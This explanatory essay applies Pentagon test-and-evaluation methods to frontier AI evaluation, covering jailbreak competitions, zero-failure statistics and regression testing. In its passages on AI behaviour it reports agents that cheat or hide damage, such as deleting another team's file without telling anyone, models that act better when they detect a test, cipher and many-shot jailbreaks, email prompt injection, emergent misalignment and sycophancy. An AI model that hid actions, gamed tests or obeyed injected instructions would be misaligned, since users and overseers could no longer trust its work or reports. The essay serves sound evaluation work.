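Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1 (a jailbreak is a way of getting round a model's safeguards). How much that finding means depends on how thorough the search was. A report on a military test against a live adversary would also judge whether the testing was adequate, covering who attacked, for how long and with what access. The military test would include the defenders too. At an AI company, these are the staff who monitor accounts and suspend suspicious ones, and their speed may matter as much as the filter's strength.

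Anthropic is more candid about what its tests could not show than a contractor would usually be. It holds its judgement on biological weapons "with some uncertainty". It also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from very low to low, after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations made it less sure. Every system card should state that models may behave differently when they are being tested.

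A system card therefore most resembles a developmental test report, though its passages about risk are unusually frank. METR did outside testing and agreed with Anthropic that the risk from automated AI research was low, but it checked only one chapter.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Researchers have already run a randomised controlled trial of AI models that closely resembles an operational test. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models would help beginners with the kind of laboratory work needed to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. The models had beaten experts on written tests of such knowledge, but nobody had shown at any significant scale that beginners could use it in a laboratory.

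The trial took place in the summer of 2025 in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to a group with the internet alone. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Staff who did not know which group a sample came from scored the results. The researchers had set the criteria beforehand but adjusted some later, including the threshold for virus production, which they lowered after the trial had ended but before they knew which participants had used AI.

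Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, against five in the internet group (6.6 per cent), a difference that chance could easily produce. In growing cells, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55 per cent of the internet group, a gap that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher success rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

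The trial shows the value of judging the user together with the tool. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. Models often gave wrong answers in one of the harder tasks, and a beginner might not have known enough to notice. None of this would appear in a written test where experts set the questions and the model answers them.

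The results also surprised specialists. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 40 per cent of the AI group to finish the core tasks, against 19 per cent of the others. Subject experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27 and 12 per cent. If specialists can be this wrong about what ordinary people will do with a model, developers have a good reason to test it with ordinary people and measure the results.

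A strict examiner would probably call the test partly adequate. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge. The participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate steps into a single project. The models also ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. This better shows what a beginner could do with a model whose safeguards had failed, but the public never had that version. A third group using the released version would have shown how much protection the filters gave.

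The trial also cannot rule out risk from today's models. In September, Anthropic judged that its model could meaningfully help make a known weapon. That judgement is compatible with the trial's result because the model is much stronger than any in the trial. Hong and colleagues published six months after their last session, whereas Anthropic released successive versions of Fable two to three months apart in the second half of 2026.

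### Testing many developers at once

Since December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan has offered a different kind of outside test through its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It tests new models from many developers on benchmarks from a set of 17 and publishes the results, with 78 model reports so far. Gray Swan keeps the test items private, so each benchmark is in effect an independent test dataset. It doesn't run every benchmark on every model, but buyers can directly compare models tested on the same one. Such comparisons are hard to make from system cards because each company chooses its own tests.

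*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark of how often AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, cheat on ordinary work. It has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant run five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file another team was still using, and did not report it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. A difference that large is useful to a buyer even if the scenarios are imperfect.

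Gray Swan recruits its live adversaries through public competitions, which can attract more attackers than most developers could put on staff. In the second half of November, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models to try to break their safeguards. About 157,000 attempts, or 2.8 per cent, succeeded, and roughly one participant in four succeeded at least once.

Rates per attempt can be misleading. Gray Swan puts the chance of breaking Astra in a single attempt to get help with biological weapons at 2.9 per cent. If attempts were independent, a person who made 24 would have a better than even chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and a company might suspend the account long before the twenty-fourth. A military tester would measure the outcome of the whole attack, with the company's monitoring staff at work, because that determines whether the attacker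 gets anything useful.

The tracker doesn't involve ordinary users doing their own jobs, so it can't show whether a model is effective or suitable. It is closer to a very good developmental test by an outsider, plus a large red-team exercise.

### A model without a single mission

The objection remains that a general-purpose model has no written mission. People use the same model to write software, plan holidays and ask about a rash, so a single verdict of "effective" would be meaningless.

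Military testers sometimes judge a system for only one use. When commanders want to send equipment to one theatre early, the Department of Defense has testers evaluate it "for that tailored use". AI testers could do the same. For a coding agent, they might give the released product to programmers at several ordinary companies for a month, count how much of its work the companies kept, record the damage it did, and have a red team plant hostile instructions in the files it reads. For medical questions, they would need patients, different measures and different threats. They could test a dangerous use in the same way, as Hong and colleagues did, and hope for a low success rate. Each report would name the use tested and apply only to that use.

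This answers the objection better for restricted access than for a general release. Anthropic knows roughly what security teams will do with Mythos, and it could make wider access depend on the results of a trial with a few of them. It can test the most common and most dangerous uses of Fable, but customers will find others within days. An army that has tested a truck only on roads can order its drivers to stay on them, whereas an AI company has only its terms of use and filters to limit what customers do.

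## How many trials a claim of safety needs

Testers also have to decide how many trials to run. A missile that hits its target in three firings out of three may be excellent, but one that misses a fifth of the time would also hit all three in about half of such tests. DOT&E's *Guidance on the use of Design of Experiments* (2010) asks the service test agencies to quantify "how much testing is enough", so that officials can weigh the cost of more trials against the added confidence.

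### Trials without a failure

The simplest case is a weapon that either works or doesn't. Call its reliability, the chance that it works on any one trial, R. If the trials are independent, the chance that it works n times in a row is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. Testers want n to be large enough that a weapon no better than the requirement would probably fail at least once. If they want confidence C, they set Rⁿ equal to 1 − C and take logarithms:

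n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For a required reliability of 90 per cent and a confidence of 80 per cent, the number of trials needed without a failure is ln(0.2) / ln(0.9), or 15.3, so the weapon must work 16 times out of 16. The 80 per cent means that a weapon with a reliability of 90 per cent or less would pass the test at most about one time in five. It does not mean that a weapon that has passed has an 80 per cent chance of meeting the requirement.

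Suppose a developer wants to claim with 95 per cent confidence that its model gives a dangerous answer to fewer than 1 in 10,000 ordinary requests. R is now 0.9999, and the formula gives 29,956 prompts without a failure. At this confidence, testers can approximate the number of prompts by dividing three by the failure rate they want to rule out, so a limit of 1 in a million would take three million. If they allow one failure, the limit of 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,000 prompts.

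A computer can easily generate 30,000 answers, but a person or a program has to grade them. If an automated grader misses a fifth of the dangerous answers and flags none in 30,000 trials, the result supports an upper limit of only about 1 in 8,000 on the rate of dangerous answers.

### Prompts that resemble one another

AI testers often write many versions of the same request, so their trials are not independent. The 30,000 prompts could, for example, be 300 scenarios with 100 wordings each. A model that handles one wording safely will probably handle the next one too, so the next one adds less information than an independent trial would.

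Statisticians measure this resemblance with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if results within a scenario are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. To estimate how many independent prompts a test is worth, they divide the total number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per scenario. With 100 prompts per scenario and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 10.9, so 30,000 prompts are worth about 2,750 independent ones. If none fails, the developer can claim a failure rate of at most roughly 1 in 900. This is only a rough guide for rare failures, because the correction was designed for averages. Testers also have to take ρ from earlier work, because they cannot estimate it from a test without failures.

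The effect can be large. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error, the usual measure of how far chance could have moved a score, so the 9,622 questions were worth about 1,000 independent ones. Repeated answers to one question also form a cluster, so Gray Swan learns less from running each variant of a cheating scenario five times than it would from five different scenarios.

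### Consumer's risk and producer's risk

The 16-trial test often rejects good weapons. One that works 95 per cent of the time is well above the requirement, but it has a 56 per cent chance of failing at least once in 16 trials. DOT&E's *Reliability Test Planning* calls the chance of rejecting a good system the producer's risk, and the chance of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk. Testers can reduce the producer's risk by running more trials and allowing a failure, as the table of passing chances shows.

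| True reliability | 16 trials, no failures allowed | 29 trials, one failure allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3% | 1% |
| 90% (the requirement) | 19% | 20% |
| 95% | 44% | 57% |
| 99% | 85% | 97% |

A graph of these figures is called an operating characteristic curve. DOT&E wants programmes to include one in the test plan for reliability, but it sets no standard level for either risk and expects each programme to justify the levels it chooses.

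AI developers would face a high producer's risk too. A model that fails once in 20,000 requests fails half as often as the 1-in-10,000 standard allows, but it would still fail the 30,000-prompt test 78 per cent of the time. The developer might then patch the model and try again with new prompts. If the patches had no effect, a model that fails exactly once in 10,000 requests would have a 23 per cent chance of at least one clean run in five attempts. A developer that reports a clean run should therefore report its other attempts as well.

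### Spreading trials across conditions

A National Academies panel once found no evidence that the operational tests it examined had been planned methodically. DOT&E has since pressed for design of experiments, which gives testers a methodical way to plan.

The method needs fewer trials because each run counts in several comparisons. If the planners of the brigade's test run each of their eight combinations twice, they have 16 runs, eight with jamming and eight without. The same 16 runs also divide into eight in darkness and eight in daylight, and into eight on the move and eight standing still. Changing one condition at a time would take 32 runs for comparisons of the same size.

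Testers should also run the combinations in random order. If all the jammed runs came at the end of the week, nobody could separate the effect of jamming from that of tiredness. The software example in DOT&E's *Design of Experiments* describes this as the major risk of incomplete randomisation.

In 2013 the test office's director, Michael Gilmore, wrote to the Navy's testers to complain about their test designs. DOT&E's *Flawed Application of Design of Experiments (DOE) to Operational Test and Evaluation* (2013) objects to reducing a test to one average, because if a system always works in one environment and never in another, a 50 per cent average describes neither. It also describes a test of a guided weapon in which every low-altitude run was at short range and every high-altitude run at long range, so the analysts could not tell whether altitude or range had caused the difference in performance.

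Gilmore also told the Navy not to rely on pass-or-fail measures, which discard information. Suppose jamming reduces the share of enemy sightings that reach the commander within five minutes from 90 to 80 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this drop by the usual statistical standard, testers need about 200 sightings with jamming and 200 without. If they record the delay in minutes, and the delays follow a bell curve, about 80 of each are enough.

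AI evaluators could use the same ideas. Suppose a model never gives a dangerous answer in any language but one, which accounts for 5 per cent of use and in which it answers 1 in 1,000 requests dangerously. Its average rate is 1 in 20,000, well within the standard, but speakers of that language get a much less safe model. To rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000, evaluators would need to run about 3,000 prompts in that language without getting a dangerous answer. They could also learn more from tests of agents by recording how far each agent got towards a harmful result, not only whether it succeeded.

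### Using data from earlier tests

Some requirements would take too long to check with operational trials alone. *Value of Statistical Thinking in DOD T and E* (2016) gives the reliability threshold for the Littoral Combat Ship's core systems as an 80 per cent chance of completing a 30-day mission without a failure. By the zero-failure formula, showing this with 80 per cent confidence would take eight failure-free missions, or 240 days.

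The Department of Defense therefore wants testers to combine contractor, developmental, operational and live-fire data with simulation results. Its 2024 instruction recommends using Bayesian methods with sequential testing, in which early results shape later trials. A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, which is a range of beliefs about the system's reliability, and updates it as results arrive.

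Take the weapon with the 90 per cent requirement, and suppose it worked 20 times out of 20 in developmental tests. The analyst initially treats every reliability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and counts each developmental trial as a fraction w of an operational one. After n operational trials without a failure, the probability that the weapon is below its requirement is:

P(R < 0.9) = 0.9^(1 + 20w + n)

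The analyst needs 15 operational successes to bring this probability below 20 per cent if w is 0, and five if w is one half. If w is 1, the weapon passes without any operational trials.

The choice of w therefore matters. Engineers may have handled the weapon in the developmental tests, and it may work only 70 per cent of the time for ordinary soldiers. It would then still pass all of five operational trials 17 per cent of the time, but all of 15 only 0.5 per cent of the time. DOT&E's *Bayesian Methods* tells testers to weight earlier data by relevance, to avoid a prior so strong that operational results can hardly change it, and to check how far the answer depends on their assumptions.

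Relevant earlier data can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. In an example from DOT&E's reliability guidance, a conventional test that allows one failure takes 7,780 miles of driving and has a 58 per cent producer's risk. The Bayesian version takes 2,940 miles and has a 5 per cent producer's risk, with the same consumer's risk.

The guidance also forbids testers to pool data from different tests and average them. AFIT, the Air Force's graduate school, distinguishes earlier data from the same distribution as the current test, which testers may pool, from related but different data, such as developmental results. Updating an AI model can move its earlier test data from the first kind to the second. If a developer ran 20,000 prompts without a failure on the old version of a model and 10,000 on the new one, it might claim 30,000 trials and an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 on the failure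 rate. But if the update changed how the model handles dangerous requests, only the last 10,000 clearly count, and they support a limit of about 1 in 3,300.

Sequential testing needs stopping rules set in advance. Suppose a programme passes at once if its weapon works 16 times out of 16, but after a single failure may run 13 more trials and pass if all of them succeed. Taken alone, 16 trials without a failure and 29 trials with one failure each meet the 80 per cent standard. Together, the two routes give a weapon with 90 per cent reliability a 27 per cent chance of passing, above the 20 per cent limit the standard implies. A proper sequential design accounts for this extra chance when setting the rules, before the first trial.

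### Error bars on small tests

DOT&E found 4 of 11 systems effective in fiscal 2025, which gives an exact 95 per cent confidence interval of about 11 to 69 per cent. If the true rate were at the lower end, four or more successes in 11 would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time, and four or fewer would be equally unlikely if it were at the upper end.

The previous nine years' rate of 53 per cent lies well inside this interval. If the true rate were still 53 per cent, about one year in five would produce four or fewer effective systems out of 11. Three more years like 2025 would bring the total to 16 out of 44, enough to exclude 53 per cent. But the interval accounts only for chance, and the rate could also fall because more difficult systems were tested.

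Many AI evaluations are small too, and their usual error bars are unreliable. The common formula for a 95 per cent interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed success rate and n is the number of tests. If a model passes 20 tests out of 20, this formula gives an interval of zero width, which implies certainty. Under the zero-failure formula, the failure rate could still be almost 14 per cent.

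Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated data with known true rates. With 100 questions, the 95 per cent intervals contained the true rate 92.5 per cent of the time. For fewer than a few hundred questions, they recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, and they consider the exact method too cautious. For 4 in 11, Wilson's method gives about 15 to 65 per cent, which doesn't change the conclusion about the Pentagon's verdicts.

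Miller recommends the common formula, which Bowyer and colleagues accept for tests with thousands of questions. To compare two models on a test of any size, Miller advises giving both the same questions and analysing the difference on each one. In a worked example where the models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, this reduces the variance by a third without adding questions.

### Failures too rare to wait for

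Even 30,000 prompts may be too few for a model that handles millions of requests a day. Researchers have begun to adapt methods from other sciences to estimate very low failure rates without waiting for the failures to appear. An early example, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), tested its methods on small models and checked the estimates against brute-force sampling. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which draws on statistical physics and computational chemistry, describes the field as still at an early stage.

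One method is importance sampling. The tester steers a model towards harmful answers, counts them, and corrects for the steering. If steering makes an answer 1,000 times as likely, each appearance counts as a thousandth of a failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that this needs 5 per cent as many samples as plain sampling. For some requests, the harmful answer appeared only after 10,000 or more attempts, so a tester who asked once would have called the model safe.

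Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, describe a method that leaves the model unchanged and periodically shifts sampling towards unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in the failure. Testers can also divide a rare event into stages. If a failure requires three steps, and each happens 1 time in 100 once the previous one has occurred, the tester can estimate the rate of each step from a few thousand runs and multiply the three rates to get 1 in a million.

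*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses stages of this kind for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. It also proposes a way to score the estimates, since underestimates can hide a real danger and overestimates can waste auditors' time. But the event it measures is whether a model ranks one particular token highest, which is much simpler than an agent sabotaging a project over several hours.

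The main difficulty is telling which unfinished runs are likely to end in failure. A tester could train a second model to recognise them, but *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that the training examples are as rare as the failure itself. Importance sampling also requires the tester to steer the model and read its probabilities, which ordinary customer access usually doesn't allow. These methods could greatly improve a developer's own estimates before they help outsiders check those estimates.

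### An attacker does not sample at random

These limits apply only to requests like the ones the testers sampled. Suppose a model's safeguards fail whenever someone writes a request in a certain cipher. Ordinary users never do this, so testing 30,000 ordinary prompts will almost certainly reveal no failures, and the claim of fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 will be true. An attacker who discovers the cipher will succeed every time and can publish the method. Similarly, a model that recognises a test and behaves better during it could pass any number of trials.

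Even against a model that meets the 1-in-10,000 standard, a program that makes 30,000 independent attempts has a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. The 2.8 per cent success rate in Gray Swan's November competition was about 280 times the rate that standard allows.

The zero-failure formula can still help if testers count whole attacks instead of prompts. Suppose a developer hires 16 red teams, gives each a month and the access a real attacker would have, and none succeeds. If the teams worked independently and resembled the real attackers, the developer could claim with 80 per cent confidence that at least 90 per cent of such attackers would fail. This would be expensive, and red teams tend to know the same tricks, so 16 teams may provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent ones. Even a sound claim would allow up to 100 successes among 1,000 attackers, and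 any attacker who succeeded could share the method with the rest.

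## Testing software that keeps changing

The results of an operational test apply to the version tested. A rifle may stay the same for years afterwards, but software can change the following week. Suppose the Army sends brigades a new version of the map program every month, and a full operational test takes eight months to plan, run and report. By the time the results are reported, the brigades are using a program eight versions newer than the one tested.

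An upgrade can also break something that used to work. DOT&E reports that this happened in the Key Management Infrastructure, which American forces use to order and distribute encryption keys. In a test that ended in January 2025, users could order, generate and transfer keys, but a function for delivering keys over a network stopped working after an upgrade. A test that finished before the upgrade would have missed the fault.

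### The Pentagon's rules for software

DoD's manual *Operational and Live Fire Test and Evaluation of Software* (2024) keeps the operational test before deployment but adds tests throughout development. It applies to software bought by any route, including the software acquisition pathway, which is for software that developers deliver in increments.

Developers first build a *minimum viable product*, an early version with basic functions that users try and comment on. The brigade's version might show only friendly units, and a few officers might report that logging in takes too long. Developers later build the *minimum viable capability release*, the first version fit for operations, which might add enemy sightings and keep working when the radio link drops. The test office plans to use data from both in its assessments.

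The software moves from the developers' computers to a test network, then to a staging network that resembles the real one, and finally to users. Between stages, it has to pass control gates, which are mandatory checks with criteria that everyone understands. The programme manager decides whether to deploy it, informed by the independent testers.

After each change, developers and testers run regression tests, which check for new faults in parts of the software that nobody meant to alter. The manual calls for these tests during building, system testing and staging, with as much automation as possible. If the map program had 2,000 checks of five minutes each, one person would need about four working weeks to repeat them. But an automated check can find only the kind of fault its author thought of, and the engineers in the example never thought to test logging in under jamming.

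The manual also calls for the depth of testing to match the risk to the mission. A new font might need only the automated checks. A new way of merging reports from two radios could show a unit in the wrong place on the map, so soldiers should try it in the field. The manual gives no formula for deciding how much testing a change needs, but it still requires plans to cover realistic mission scenarios for each release.

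To keep up, the testers work inside the development cycle. The programme manager must give them access to the contractor's code repositories, test scripts and pipeline (the automated system that builds and delivers each version). Test results must reach a shared store in near real time. If these data are not enough for a verdict, the service test agency must run its own test with trained users. However, the manual asks the agency to embed its people and tools in the development cycle only "as resources allow", so a short-staffed agency may just read the developer's results without having its own people there.

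The testers must also check rollback, the return to an earlier version when a new one causes trouble. For the brigade, they would need to know whether going back to last month's program erases this morning's enemy sightings. They also attack the pipeline, because an intruder there could alter the program for every brigade at once.

### GAO's review of the policies

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compared Pentagon policy with four practices its auditors saw at leading companies. These companies involve testers in early decisions, test in repeated cycles and collect users' opinions throughout. They also use digital twins, which are virtual models of a product, and digital threads, which link its data from design onwards.

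The policies for software and urgent purchases contained some of this, but those for major programmes and the middle tier, which account for most weapons spending, contained little. GAO also examined eight programmes, and officials in nearly half said they had not consulted testers when drawing up their acquisition strategy, the overall plan for buying the system. This can cause delays later. Air Force testers said that getting data and models from a contractor had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiation because the contract had not secured them.

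The department accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. The Army and the Air Force agreed to all of theirs, though the Air Force said its policy already met two. The Navy refused to require user agreements, which set out how users will give feedback throughout testing. It said that under its policy, programmes already worked with fleet operators to choose the tasks and measures for a test. GAO replied, reasonably, that helping to plan a test is different from commenting on each version.

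The department also asked GAO to estimate what the changes would cost and save, but GAO did not. The review examined policies and planning documents, so it can't show how much faster or better weapons would be if programmes followed the four practices. The F-35 fighter's software programme gives some reason for caution, because it was already supposed to work in short cycles.

### The F-35's new computers

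The F-35's Block 4 modernisation adds capabilities in increments, and many of them depend on TR-3, a set of new computers, memory and cockpit displays. According to DOT&E, the first TR-3 software was meant only to run functions that already worked on the older TR-2 computers, in time for aircraft due in 2023. Developmental tests found problems with both the hardware and the software, and new aircraft went from the factory into storage. The hold on deliveries lasted a year, according to *GAO*, an Air & Space Forces Magazine report on an audit of the programme.

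To stabilise the software, the programme produced a truncated version with some combat functions disabled, although older F-35s already had them. The armed services and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, agreed to accept this version, and deliveries restarted in July 2024. In Losey's *F-35 deliveries resume, but upgrade delays have ripple effects* (2024), the commander of US Air Forces in Europe warned: "Don't think that the TR-3 problems are over". The Pentagon withheld $5 million per jet until the new aircraft could fly in combat (Losey, *US has accepted 36 upgraded F-35s since lifting delivery pause*, 2024).

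By the end of September 2025 the manufacturer had delivered 158 aircraft with TR-3, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, but none of those the American services had received was combat-capable. Accepting them was not necessarily a mistake, since pilots can train in aircraft that cannot fight, but in the manual's terms they were closer to a minimum viable product than to a release fit for operations. The programme office judged the first two TR-3 versions unsuitable even for operational testing, and DOT&E expects that testing to begin with the third.

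The older aircraft had trouble too. The table covers the last three versions of their software.

| | 30R06 | 30R07 | 30R08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterations planned | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Iterations needed | 7 | 8 | At least 13 |
| Months from first developmental flight to release | 13 | 13 | More than 45 |
| All planned capabilities delivered | Yes | No | No |

Version 30R07 of the F-35's software reached the field in the planned month, but with some capabilities missing. The next version was due in March 2023. In February 2024 the test team stopped operational testing because of critical faults and unstable software, and dedicated operational tests did not begin until September 2025. As a result, the F-35 gained no new combat capability in fiscal 2025.

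During that year the test team wrote 17 deficiency reports on 30R08, six of them in the most severe category. Many concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions, which DOT&E takes as a sign of inadequate integration and regression testing. Short cycles help only if each one improves the software, and repeated regressions like these can cancel that benefit.

GAO reported in September 2025 that Block 4 was more than $6 billion over its original cost estimate and at least five years late. Lockheed Martin planned to start delivering combat-capable TR-3 aircraft in 2026. Software delays were still affecting the readiness of new aircraft, according to TechRadar's *800+ F-35 airplane fleet struggles to justify $1.6 trillion price tag*, which describes a later GAO review.

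### Fielding faster than testing

Douglas Schmidt, who signed the software manual, and Nickolas Guertin were the last two Senate-confirmed directors of the test office. Schmidt, Guertin and Robert argue in *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* that the military can now field software "faster than [it] can be objectively assessed". In 2024, for example, the Navy updated a warship's combat software at sea. They also cite a study in which the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, found that the gap between fielding and testing was widening.

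Their remedy is faster testing, with more automation and simulation. In a shorter article, *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, Schmidt and Guertin (2025) propose that front-line units try small updates alongside proven systems, with commanders able to reverse the updates. They insist that people validate the automated tools before using them and that no opaque algorithm certify a weapon by itself.

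They also argue that cutting tests can slow the adoption of new technology, because commanders hesitate to rely on a system whose limits they don't know. This is plausible, but they offer no measurements, and as former directors they naturally sympathize with the office. The F-35 only partly fits their argument. Its operational testers spent much of their time waiting for software stable enough to test, which faster testing would not have produced.

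### What counts as a new AI model

Besides its weights, an AI product has a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), tools, safeguards such as filters, and a context length (the amount of text the model can consider at once).

A change outside a model's weights can greatly affect how it behaves. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. xAI said the cause was independent of the underlying model and blamed an update to the code around it, which had brought back old instructions and was active for 16 hours. An evaluation of the weights alone would not have found this fault.

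Changes to the weights are harder to contain than changes to ordinary code. A programmer can often tell which functions an edit might affect and choose regression tests accordingly, but a model uses many of the same weights for very different tasks. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers, such as malicious advice, about a fifth of the time on selected questions unrelated to code. A developer that retrains a model for one purpose therefore can't assume that its other behaviour is unchanged.

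New tools let a model do things it could previously only describe, such as deleting a database. Looser safeguards let users reach abilities the model already had, which is the difference between Anthropic's Fable and Mythos. A longer context lets an agent keep track of a longer task, but it also lets an attacker fill the prompt with hundreds of examples of a model answering harmful requests, which can make the model less likely to refuse them.

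For testing purposes, then, a version is the whole combination. A developer should record the combination used in each evaluation and say which later combinations it believes the results still cover.

### What prompts a new evaluation

Developers' published frameworks have mostly tied new evaluations to gains in capability. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for a comprehensive assessment when automated tests showed a fourfold increase in effective compute since the last fully assessed model, or when six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods had built up. Effective compute is a measure that combines computing power with more efficient methods. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. In practice, it published separate system cards for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 in November, even though the version number had changed only slightly.

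The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is broader. It covers new frontier models and updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability. It also covers significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as adding major features or publishing its weights, if OpenAI judges that they mean the earlier assessment no longer reasonably applies.

The law leaves similar room for judgement. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one, but it does not define "substantially modified".

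Triggers based on capability are sensible for dangers that grow with capability, such as help with biological weapons. But they can miss a change that makes a model behave much worse without making it more capable, as xAI's change did.

### A rule for how much to retest

A developer could adapt the Pentagon's approach by running automated regression tests after every change and adding other tests according to what the change might affect. The table lists suggested minimum tests for each kind of change.

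| Change | What could go wrong | Tests to add to the automated run |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Different tone, refusals or obedience to users | Human review of sample conversations |
| New tool | Harmful actions; hostile instructions in what the tool reads | Ability tests with the tool; red team attack through it |
| Changed safeguard | Dangerous answers reach users | Live attack on the complete product |
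| Longer context | Greater ability on long tasks; new jailbreaks | Long-task tests; attacks with very long prompts |
| Retrained weights | Any behaviour could change | Full tests of abilities, behaviour and safeguards |
| Publication of weights | Users remove safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies | Full tests with the safeguards removed |

Suppose the last fully tested version of a coding agent gave no dangerous answers to 30,000 independent prompts, and the developer now lets it read and send email. The automated run uses 3,000 fresh prompts. If the change has raised the rate of dangerous answers to 1 in 1,000, the run has a 95 per cent chance of revealing at least one.

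Even 3,000 requests without a failure would be too few to renew the earlier claim of fewer than 1 failure in 10,000. A single failure should lead to an investigation and a larger test, but it should not automatically block the change, because a model that fails on average once in 10,000 requests has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 3,000.

If none of the 3,000 prompts involves email, the run also provides little evidence about the new danger. So a red team sends the agent messages with hidden instructions to forward private files. If 299 independent attempts all fail, the developer can claim with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 attempts of that kind would succeed. That may not be good enough for an agent that reads thousands of strangers' messages a day. The developer could then require the user to approve each outgoing email, and repeat the attack with that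 safeguard.

The developer should release the email tool to a few customers first, after checking that it can switch the tool off without losing their work. Companies can reverse changes to a model that runs on their own computers. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI began withdrawing an update to GPT-4o three days after release because the update had made the model too flattering. But switching off the email tool would not recall a private file that the agent had already sent.

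Small changes can also add up. If a developer lets each update lower a safety score by one percentage point, ten updates could take it from 98 to 88 per cent without triggering an alarm. Each version should therefore be compared with the last fully tested one, and a full evaluation should be done after a fixed period even if every change has been small.

The rule depends heavily on who classifies the changes. A product team facing a launch date will be tempted to describe a new tool as a minor feature. Under the Pentagon's manual, testers help set priorities and can see the developer's pipeline. An AI company could give an outside evaluator a running log of changes and the right to request a deeper test. It could also publish its reasons whenever it refused a request.

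## How the Pentagon tests AI systems

Programmers write the rules that ordinary software follows, but an AI system learns many of its rules from examples, so testers have to examine those examples as well as the finished system. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) gives the Department of Defense's procedure for operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

The manual does not cover frontier models, because it excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Frontier models are generative, and developers usually train them partly by reinforcement learning. The department said it would update the manual when test procedures for these kinds of AI matured, but it does not appear to have done so. In July 2026, the test office's policy page, *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, still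 listed the December 2024 manuals and no replacement.

Despite this exclusion, the department's general instruction on testing still applies to systems bought through the normal acquisition process, whatever kind of AI they contain. But testers of a frontier model have no approved procedure for problems specific to AI. They could still use much of the manual, whose instructions already include planning for hallucinations, the false or nonsensical outputs that chatbots are known to produce.

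### Four datasets

The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that people have labelled with the right answers. Suppose a contractor is training a model to find tanks in drone photographs. The manual divides the photographs into four sets.

| Dataset | Purpose | Who sees it | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | To teach the model | Developer and testers | 100,000 photographs from a desert range |
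| Validation | To check the model's progress and adjust the training settings | Developer and testers | 1,000 more from the same range |
| Test | To measure the finished model | Developer and testers | Another 1,000 from the same range |
| Independent test | To measure how the model does in realistic and unfamiliar conditions | Testers only | 5,000 new photographs, some with snow, smoke, decoys or a dirty lens |

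Testers may not use the training set to judge operational performance, since a model can memorise its examples. Validation scores also overstate performance, though less obviously, because the contractor uses them to choose a version. Suppose the contractor trains 100 versions, each of which would be right about 90 per cent of the time on new photographs from the range. On a validation set of 1,000 photographs, the standard error of a score is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or 0.95 percentage points. If the scores vary independently, the highest of the 100 will on average be 2.5 standard errors too high, at 92.4 per cent. The contractor would pick that version, but it would still be right only about 90 per cent of the time on new photographs.

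The test set corrects for this because the contractor uses it only after training has finished. But its photographs may come from the same desert as the training photographs. A model that has learned to detect dark shapes on pale sand would then do well on the test set but badly in a different landscape, such as Norway's.

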